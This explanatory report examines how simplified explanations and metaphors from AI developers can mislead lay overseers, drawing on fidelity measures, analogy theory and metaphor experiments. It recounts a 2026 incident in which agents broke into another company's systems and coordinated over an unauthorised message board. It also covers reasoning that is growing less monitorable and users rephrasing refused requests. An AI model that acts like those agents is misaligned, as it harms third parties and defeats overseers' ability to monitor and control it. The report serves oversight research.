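# How simplified explanations from developers can mislead non-expert AI overseers

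## Who oversees AI developers without being able to check what they say?

Legislators write the laws that bind artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Regulators collect the developers' incident notices and safety plans, judges hear lawsuits against them, and in a few places auditors will soon check whether they follow the rules. Most of these people trained in law, accounting or politics. They rarely have the records that show how an AI system behaved, and much of what they know comes from the developer's plain-language explanations, which often use a comparison with something familiar. They are lay overseers, meaning people with authority over an AI developer who lack the expertise or the access to check its technical claims.

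### Some basic terms

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

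During training, the developer runs the model on vast amounts of text and on practice tasks, and an automatic procedure gradually shifts the model's weights towards outputs that score better. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour down as rules. So when a senator asks why a model did something, there is usually no line of code to point to, and the developer's answer is a hypothesis.

An evaluation is a test that the developer or an outsider gives a model to learn what it can do or tends to do. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and given a goal to pursue over many steps without approval for each one. Misalignment is behaviour that the developers did not intend, which is roughly the definition that *AI models are escaping their cages*, a page on Representative Ted Lieu's website, gives constituents. The term is broad enough to cover both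 a model that flatters its users and one that hides evidence of what it did.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators read it for clues to why a model acted as it did. It is an imperfect record because the written steps may not match the process that produced the output, and it may be getting worse. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, replied, "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

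Monitoring means watching a model's actions and written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers give much of this work to other models, because agents produce far more text than people can read. Monitoring works less well when the reasoning becomes unclear. Senator Blumenthal of Connecticut pointed out in a letter to OpenAI (Blumenthal, 2026) that the company itself had described GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, as "less monitorable".

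### What each overseer decides, and what the developer sends

Legislators rely on testimony, private briefings and letters when they decide whether to pass a law, what it should require and whether to open an investigation. The witnesses at a House hearing on AI security in June 2026 included a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large developers (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Developers can also decline to testify. In September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined the invitation, according to the subcommittee's chairman, so senators heard outside experts. One of them, Chris Painter, is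 president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. He told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Such meetings cover many subjects in little time. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which members raised federal workers' use of chatbots, faked pornographic images, the war with Iran, energy use and the possibility that the AI race would end in "our own destruction". A member with only a few minutes for each subject will accept a short answer and move on.

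Letters leave more room for detail, but the developer still chooses what to include in its reply. In August, Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for the logs of the July incident. The company directed him to a conference talk, a blog post, an outside assessment and technical reports by other firms. Casar wrote back that the logs were still missing, as were the agents' exact task instructions and scoring incentives: "Both reports describe them; neither releases them." The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, then opened his own investigation, with 16 questions and a demand for records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

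Regulators receive documents on a schedule, but most of the documents are summaries. Under California's law, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They publish a safety framework explaining how they manage such risks, and they publish further summaries when they release a model. Those provisions don't require them to hand over the underlying assessments.

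The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office to send the Legislature an anonymous, aggregated report each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. California legislators will therefore read a summary of short statements that developers wrote about themselves. The original incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so most outsiders can't compare them with the summary.

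Illinois and New York require AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the July incident, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In Illinois the 72 hours start only when the developer has grounds to believe that an incident occurred, but a notice sent three days later will probably still lack detail and could contain honest mistakes.

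Other regulators ask companies for information. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating several companies in September 2025 over the harm their chatbots might do to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). The White House's review of new models before release is voluntary, and Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called the standards behind it "opaque".

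A judge decides whether a developer broke the law and what it must do about it. The judge relies on information from the two sides, including written pleadings, documents that each can force the other to produce, and expert witnesses. In September 2026 the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Before granting the injunction, a judge would want to know whether OpenAI can make its agents obey it, and OpenAI is the party that knows the most about that. The Raine family's suit, which blames OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot for their teenage son's suicide, raises a different difficulty because the court may have to decide how much months of the chatbot's replies changed his behaviour.

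Auditors are the newest of the four. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the state's AI safety law, explains each deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer sends the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and publishes a redacted copy. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The law also requires technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. But the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accountancy, and the person who signs the report could still be an accountant relying on a specialist colleague's word. Much of the auditor's work is also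 checking whether the developer followed a framework that it wrote itself, and that framework may be weak.

### Why nobody can work from the whole record

Overseers who demanded the complete record every time would receive more than their staff could read, as the July incident shows. OpenAI's technical report on the incident was 37 pages long, and a separate analysis by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A diligent staff member could read both in a couple of days. But the outside analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was based on about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent's actions and reasoning. Many of them were several million tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, about three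 quarters of a word in English).

If the average was, conservatively, one million, the transcripts would hold about a billion words. Reading them full-time at 250 words a minute would take one person more than thirty years. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement and reliability well below a human researcher's and found their work hard to spot-check. Even the experts' account was a simplification, based partly on simplifications by AI agents.

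Volume is only part of the trouble. A model's behaviour also varies from run to run and shifts with small changes in the task. A legislator would most naturally ask whether OpenAI's agents attack other companies. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to communicate, about 700 of which went on to join the attack. Answering "no" would therefore be false, but "yes" would be misleading about ordinary use. Whether "rarely" is accurate depends on how many runs one counts and under what conditions, and the overseer does not have those figures. An accurate answer would give a set of rates and the conditions they apply to, which hardly anyone does aloud at a hearing.

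The developer may not understand the behaviour either. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described aligning AI agents as "more like psychology than engineering", and said that the agents in the July incident had apparently earned reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations beforehand. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who admitted to barely looking at raw code any more and relying on the models' own explanations. Kokotajlo is a critic who left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it. But Robert Atkinson, a technology think tank founder who told the House roundtable that he did not think AI would kill us, also said there that "we need to know a lot more about how the models work."

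Even a perfectly candid company can give an overseer only limited information. Its full account, meaning the most complete description of the model's behaviour that it could give from its records, can still contain mistakes. Some statements that later prove misleading will therefore have been honest errors.

### Lacking expertise and lacking access

An overseer who cannot check a claim may lack knowledge, records, or both, and the remedies differ. A legislator can hire specialists or borrow them from a university, but they cannot read logs that the developer withholds. The logs alone would not have helped Casar much either, because analysing them takes a lot of computing. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models to analyse its share of the data, and OpenAI supplied that computing free of charge.

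METR had expert knowledge but still depended on OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates under investigation. The investigators could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, though they could request further data. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report and limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigation did not cover the claims in OpenAI's own report or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

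OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the team pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided much fuller data. METR called the company very forthcoming and said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. Kokotajlo told senators that the investigation was like being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death while being blocked from asking about the other dinosaur escapes. This comparison is also a simplification, because it conveys the narrow scope well but leaves out the two return invitations.

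Developers have so far granted this kind of access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models earlier in 2026, according to the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. After the July incident, two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate such an event, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. In July 2026, six members of the House proposed security audits by government-accredited auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Measures like these would help examiners, but senators, agency heads and judges would still receive a short version from them.

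For most decisions, then, an overseer will hear a short, plain-language account from someone who knows far more and usually has a stake in the outcome. The account may keep everything that matters to the decision, it may be wrong because the developer is wrong, or someone may have chosen its words and omissions to get a particular result. It could sound much the same in all three cases, so an overseer who cannot check the claims needs another way to tell a good simplification from a self-serving one.

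## What makes a simplification faithful, and what makes it a strategic framing?

A self-serving simplification can also be a good one. A company that badly wants a permit may send the regulator a short, flattering account that is still adequate. Misleading accounts can also come from companies with nothing to gain. An overseer therefore needs to find out both whether the short account leads to the right decision and why its author left out what they did.

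### Faithful for which decision?

A simplification is faithful if an overseer who reasons correctly from it reaches the decision that the full account would support. Faithfulness therefore depends on what the overseer is deciding. Suppose a developer tells a court system that its model invents about one legal citation in fifty. That figure is probably enough if the court is deciding whether clerks may use the model for drafts that a lawyer will check. If the court is deciding whether tenants without lawyers may use the model to write their own filings, the figure alone can be unfaithful, because the court also needs to know whether the invented citations cluster in eviction cases.

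Whether a simplification is faithful also depends on what the listener already knows. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) give the example of Alice, who comes back from a work trip with a tan. When her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, she says she was just in Rome. That's a good answer if Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the answer is still true but less good. Similarly, an engineer who hears that a developer "trained the model to refuse" will infer that training makes refusals likely, not certain, but a senator may not.

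*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) quantifies a similar idea by measuring how much an explanation improves people's performance on a particular task. It covers two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify text. Explanations reliably helped people spot fake hotel reviews, but most added little to what people could work out unaided when the task was to tell positive texts from negative ones.

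The definition assumes a careful overseer because no developer can guard against every misreading. But a careful overseer also draws ordinary inferences from what a statement literally says, so a true statement can still be unfaithful if those inferences are false.

### Why the author left things out

A strategic framing is an explanation whose author chose the wording and omissions to influence the overseer's decision. Because this definition depends on the author's motives, two companies could send identical letters and only one of them would be framing strategically.

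Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to order a coding agent off the market after it deleted customers' files. The developer's records show three deletions in 50,000 sessions, all due to one feature that the developer has since switched off. An engineer writes to the regulator, "This happened three times, and we have switched off the feature that caused it." She leaves out the error codes and version numbers because they wouldn't affect the decision. Her letter is a faithful simplification rather than a strategic framing, since the regulator lets the agent stay on the market, as they would have done after reading the full records.

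Suppose the press office rewrites the letter. It tests five versions on a panel of former officials, picks the most reassuring one and cuts a line admitting that a rival company found the bug. The letter is now a strategic framing because the office chose it to reassure, but it's still faithful because the regulator makes the same decision and would have made it with the line left in.

If the press office instead knows that the feature is still running for the developer's largest corporate clients and writes in the letter, "Consumers no longer have access to the feature," a regulator will naturally conclude that the danger is over. That sentence is a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads by omission, and the letter is both strategic and unfaithful.

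An honest developer can do just as much damage by being wrong. Suppose the engineer searches the logs for one deletion command, finds three cases and reports three, but the agent also used a second command forty times. She believes what her letter says, but the regulator still leaves on the market an agent they would have withdrawn if she had searched the logs properly. Something similar could easily have happened in the July 2026 incident if a journalist had questioned a sincere OpenAI spokesperson before the company realised that its models were responsible.

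If nobody had logged the other forty deletions, the full account would also be wrong, and the engineer's letter would be a faithful summary of a bad record. A regulator who suspects this needs better logging or independent tests, because a longer letter would contain the same mistake.

Real letters are harder to classify than these. A lawyer may cut a sentence because of a pending lawsuit, without thinking about the regulator. An engineer may check an unfavorable number three times and a favorable one once, without noticing the difference. Neither case is clearly strategic framing or clearly free of it. A misleading statement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer lied. The statement needs correcting in any case, but how much the overseer should trust the developer's next letter depends on how the error came about.

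### Fidelity, and where the misses fall

Faithfulness is hard to measure, so researchers often measure fidelity instead, which is the share of cases in which a simple account predicts what the system actually does. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, study simple models that imitate complicated ones. Write *B(x)* for the complicated system's decision on case *x* and *E(x)* for the decision that the simple explanation predicts. Over *N* cases,

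$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big)$$

where, in the simplest version, *L* is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. An explanation in ordinary words makes no predictions by itself, but researchers can give people the explanation and the input, ask them to guess what the system did, and count how often they are right.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's AI system has decided 1,000 loan applications. The developer explains that it approves anyone whose income is at least four times the repayments. This rule matches 970 of the decisions, so its overall fidelity is 97%. But all 30 mismatches are among the 100 applicants who recently immigrated, so fidelity is 70% for them and 100% for the other 900.

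Suppose also that the rule would approve 60% of each group, and that every miss is a person the rule would approve but the system turned down. The system then approves 540 of the 900 (60%) but only 30 of the 100 immigrants (30%). A regulator who knew only the rule would wrongly believe that the system approves both groups at the same rate.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each case scores +1 when the explanation wrongly predicts approval, −1 when it wrongly predicts refusal and 0 when it is right, the difference between the two groups' average scores equals the amount by which the explanation misstates the gap in approval rates. Here the averages are 0.30 and 0, so the rule fails to show a 30-point gap. If 15 of the 30 misses had gone the other way, they would have cancelled out the other 15, and the rule would have shown the approval rates correctly, with fidelity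 for the immigrants still at 70%. An overseer therefore needs to know which way the misses go as well as whom they affect.

The problem also occurs in real data, though the invented case is extreme. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four ways of producing explanations on data about people's incomes, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it fell as much as 21% below the average. Retraining the explanations to treat the groups more evenly narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that researchers have shown more generally that explanations can look accurate and fair while hiding discrimination.

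The bank's rule is still useful for some purposes. A manager estimating how much money to set aside for new loans would predict 600 approvals and get 570, which is close enough. But a regulator investigating discrimination can't rely on the rule, and couldn't tell that from the headline figure of 97%.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Overseers rarely see a fidelity figure, and instead judge whether an explanation makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this tells them very little. They separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A developer can train a program to write explanations using examples that people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but this training doesn't guarantee that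 they describe what the model did.

They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would act on it with confidence. People can't spot the problem by reading more closely, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary."

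This use of "faithful" is narrower than the decision-based one, and an explanation can meet the decision-based standard without meeting this one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly drove each answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to a wrong answer. Yet they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached any of its answers.

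In this case a false account leads people to better decisions, which is awkward for a definition based on decisions. The best reply is probably to accept the result for that one decision and point out that overseers rarely use an explanation only once. A regulator who kept a product on the market because of an explanation will want to use that explanation again to judge whether a proposed repair will work, and a made-up one would be useless for that. A count is enough if an overseer only needs to know how often a model does something, but judging whether a fix will hold requires something closer to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

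Jacovi and Goldberg also think a perfectly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong about some inputs. They want researchers to grade how faithful an explanation is for each task and type of input instead. The loan rule would then get a high grade for 900 applicants and a low grade for 100, which is more useful than arguing about whether the system "really" works that way.

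### How a listener fills in an analogy

When a developer offers a comparison instead of a rule, the overseer has to infer more and can check less. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) is the standard account of how people interpret comparisons. Its central claim is that people carry over relations between things from the familiar subject to the unfamiliar one, and mostly leave behind the things' own features. For example, someone who learns that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons go around the nucleus as planets go around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

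People carry over only some relations when they compare the atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit depend on each other, so people carry them over together, but the sun's heat is not part of that system.

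Once listeners have matched up the two systems, they fill in whatever is missing. If heat is like water and a house in winter is like a container, they infer without being told that a gap in the wall lets heat out, just as a hole in a container lets water out. In the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) stresses that such inferences may be false and that people have to evaluate them. They should check that the matches are consistent, that the inferences don't contradict what they already know about the unfamiliar subject and, if they have a goal, that the inferences are relevant to it.

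A lay overseer can manage the first and third of these checks but will struggle to compare the inferences with facts about AI, because they usually don't know those facts. Judging the analogy by how apt it feels won't help much either. In the experiments Gentner described in 1983, people rated analogies highest when they found the most relations in them, whether or not those relations were true.

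### What "guardrails" leads people to expect

Companies often call the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests its "guardrails". The metaphor compares harmful requests to cars, the harm to a drop beside the road, and the safeguards to the barrier that keeps cars from going over. Listeners fill in the rest from what they know about roads. Most people picture a guardrail as stopping every car, so they may assume that the safeguards stop every harmful request.

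A model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests still answers 1,000 out of every million, so it is a less solid barrier than it sounds. Unlike a driver who hits a guardrail, a user can also rephrase a refused request and try again many times. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a user who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer.

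Those 1,000 answers would be a nuisance if they were rude poems, but could be catastrophic if they were usable recipes for a nerve agent. "Guardrails" is a faithful simplification for a legislator who only wants to know whether a company has any safeguards. It probably isn't for one deciding whether to require the company to keep monitoring the model after release, because the word suggests a road barrier, which works without anyone watching it.

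Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make that last point about regulation, which politicians also describe as guardrails. They argue that the word suggests fixed rules that need no further human attention, and that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for such rules. They prefer the word "leashes", because a leash allows some freedom of movement and protects people only while somebody holds the handle. This analogy seems to fit better, but a listener might still infer from it that the owner can always pull the dog back.

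However, using the word "guardrails" is not evidence of bad faith. Researchers also use it in technical papers not meant for legislators, so an engineer who repeats it at a hearing may mislead everyone in the room without intending to.

### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

"Guardrails" describes only the safeguards. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies and other framings for AI itself in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. He sorted them into five themes, and the table gives one example from each theme.

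| Theme | Example | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Opacity and loss of human control |
| How it works | Autocomplete on steroids | Bias, mimicry and fundamental limits |
| How people relate to it | Frontier | Novelty, danger, opportunity and little oversight |
| What people use it for | Nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states and proliferation |
| Its side effects | Toxin | Damage to the reliability of online information |

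Some of these metaphors conflict. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, "black box" implies that nobody can understand how an AI system functions, whereas "organism", another of the 55, implies that researchers can discover and explain it. Maas adds that "black box" can also draw attention away from the human decisions behind a system, which would suit a developer who prefers not to discuss them. A regulator who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which may not cover risks that arise during development.

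Maas doesn't want policymakers to give up analogies, and doubts that they could. He suggests that they ask what else someone could have compared the system to, which features the comparison hides, and what follows from hiding them. His survey doesn't show how much a comparison changes anyone's decision, which experiments would have to measure.

### When a falsehood is useful

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks that a departure from the truth, which so far has looked like a drawback, can be a benefit. Under the ideal gas law, *pV = nRT*, a gas's pressure times its volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times its temperature. The law rests on the false assumption that gas molecules do not attract one another. Elgin (2022) notes in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that physicists can make another equation as precise as they like by adding terms. They still use the simple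 law at low pressure, where the attraction makes almost no difference.

Elgin thinks scientists should leave such things out, not just that they may, because "Too much information occludes patterns." Someone who sees ten extra terms in an equation will reasonably assume that they matter. Similarly, a regulator who reads only a summary of 1,300 transcripts of agents at work may understand an incident better than one who reads them all, provided the summariser left out the right things.

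Other philosophers object that explanations have to be true, or nearly so, and that false assumptions only help people reach them. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, sides with Elgin but reports that both camps accept some requirement of accuracy. For Elgin, how accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. An economist can treat car buyers as perfectly rational, since their individual quirks cancel out in total sales. A psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars can't make that assumption, because the quirks are her subject. The loan rule doesn't work for the regulator for much the same reason.

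Elgin's defence of idealisations in science only partly covers developers' simplifications. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure, and they can switch to a better equation when it does. A legislator who hears that a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests doesn't know when that figure stops holding. The developer could explain this limit in a few more seconds by adding, "when people ask directly; we haven't measured it for people who keep trying."

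### Is every description a framing?

If every account leaves something out, "strategic framing" might seem to be just a negative label for ordinary description. Elgin herself writes that "the truth is never the whole truth." Maas holds that in some sense a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, an October 2026 paper on software that detects fake reviews, likewise describes explanations as accounts that suit a particular practice rather than as "neutral mirrors".

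Some framings are still better than others, and we can see what a framing leaves out without first finding a neutral wording. For example, "the model refused 99.9% of harmful requests" and "the model answered 1,000 harmful requests" can both describe the same test. If overseers also know that there were a million harmful requests, they can work out either statement from the other, so a careful overseer will reach the same decision from both. Without the total, the percentage doesn't show how many harmful requests the model answered, and the count doesn't show how rare those answers were.

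People can draw false inferences from a metaphor, even if the metaphor itself can't be wrong. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Critics replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Whether a program contains copies of pictures is a factual question that experts can investigate, even if people never agree on which comparison is more apt. Maas agrees that analogies can mislead by "alleging certain characteristics that do not actually exist."

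Every author has to leave something out, but they can choose what to keep based on what the overseer needs to know to decide well, rather than what is most likely to persuade them. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the author would have kept an omitted fact if it had supported the opposite conclusion. The press office that cut the line about a rival finding the bug would surely have kept it if the company's own staff had found the bug first.

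The full account may not support any single decision. A legislator who cares mainly about jobs and one who cares mainly about privacy could read the same complete record and vote differently. Faithfulness therefore has to be defined for each legislator: a simplification is faithful if a legislator with given priorities would vote the same way after reading it as after reading the complete record. A short statement to a committee of twenty could then be faithful for fifteen members and unfaithful for five, and the developer may not know which five.

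## How do easy explanations and metaphors change a lay person's judgement?

Psychologists have measured three effects of easy explanations and vivid metaphors. Someone who hears one may change their mind, become more confident in their own judgement, or feel less need to ask an expert. The last two could be worse for an overseer, because a good adviser can correct a false belief only if the overseer asks for advice.

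### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read the same crime figures but with crime described as a virus infecting the city. In the beast group, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mainly proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

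The students didn't seem to notice the metaphor's influence. When asked to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor. Most underlined the crime statistics, which can't explain the difference between the two groups because both read the same ones.

In a second experiment, run online, the two versions differed by only one word ("beast" or "virus"), and the gap was about as large (71% to 54%). The gap disappeared in a third experiment, where people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. So the words' associations alone don't seem to be enough. People have to apply the comparison to crime, as Gentner's account of analogy would predict.

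The fourth experiment is probably the most relevant to legislators. Participants chose one of four subjects to investigate before advising the city, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. A senator who accepts a developer's comparison might similarly ask staff to research the wrong question, even if they could answer it accurately. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, but that experiment had fewer than 200 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference.

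### A failed replication and a reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphors still affected which policies people chose from a list. But neither set of experiments had a neutral version, so they couldn't show how much either metaphor had changed people's views. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem"). They also wrote versions without the paragraph's other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's preferences both before and after they read the paragraph.

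The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime, whatever the wording, did shift people toward enforcement rather than reform. The average number of enforcement policies in a person's top two rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each and less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small metaphor effect. The fourth had 1,026 participants and about an 80% chance, and its averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version.

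Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed one of the five policies on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted it as enforcement, as people had rated it in 2011, but a new sample in 2014 rated it closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and combined part of the fourth experiment's data with a new experiment of their own. With the new classification, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers preferred enforcement. With the old one, the same data showed a stronger preference for enforcement among virus readers.

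They had a principled reason for the change, but a result that reverses when one item moves is weak evidence. In the combined data, 24% of beast readers also chose economic reform, compared with 18% of virus readers, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Their better evidence comes from another new experiment, which left out the disputed policy and asked 521 participants to choose between street patrols and school reform. In that experiment, 61.0% of beast readers chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of virus readers. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the metaphor had no effect.

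The metaphor therefore probably changes some people's minds, but by about 4 to 8 percentage points rather than the 18 found in the first experiment. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor made more difference than political party, but in their 2015 experiment 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's. Legislators probably hold firmer views than strangers reading about an imaginary city, but a shift of eight points would be one or two votes in a committee of twenty, which is enough to decide a close vote.

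### Metaphors for AI

People know less about AI than about crime, so one might expect wording to matter more. The evidence so far suggests otherwise.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common answers compared it to a tool, a brain or a search engine, while 57 people called it a thief. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

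These links were weak. People's demographics, their use of AI and the survey date explained 12% of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor explained another 3%, and how warm, competent and human-like it made AI sound added 6%. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show causation. Someone who already trusts AI is more likely to call it a friend, so a regulator won't necessarily trust a model more because its developer calls it an assistant.

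Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views of it. They randomly assigned American online participants to read seven or eight pages about AI in either human-like or plain wording. Where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings, and on the other it was inconclusive.

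Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they trusted safety testing less. The second result is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, and had no comparison group for these readers. So people can change their minds about AI in one sitting, but they seem to respond to what a text claims rather than to whether it describes AI in human terms.

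An earlier experiment on trust supports the same conclusion. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), 954 people read about fictional AI products, and those who saw human-like descriptions were no more likely to trust the products overall.

A common worry is that human-like terms shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that build and deploy AI, as Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues. Hou and colleagues' results count against this, because people who read the human-like versions held developers about as responsible as other readers did. Brookings also makes an argument that doesn't depend on readers' opinions. A contract that requires a system to "see an apple" is hard to enforce, because it doesn't specify under what conditions or how often the system may fail.

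Neither experiment tested the kind of comparison that developers often make. People may ignore the word "think" because they are so used to hearing it applied to computers, but "guardrails" implies something specific about how well a safeguard works. The crime experiments used comparisons more like "guardrails", and they suggest a small effect.

### Easy texts and confidence

Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have studied simplification without metaphors. In their early experiments, people without medical training read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with those terms put into everyday words. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and were less keen to consult an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect. They consider the extra confidence a mistake, because a reader who understands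 a paragraph about a disease still can't tell whether it is right.

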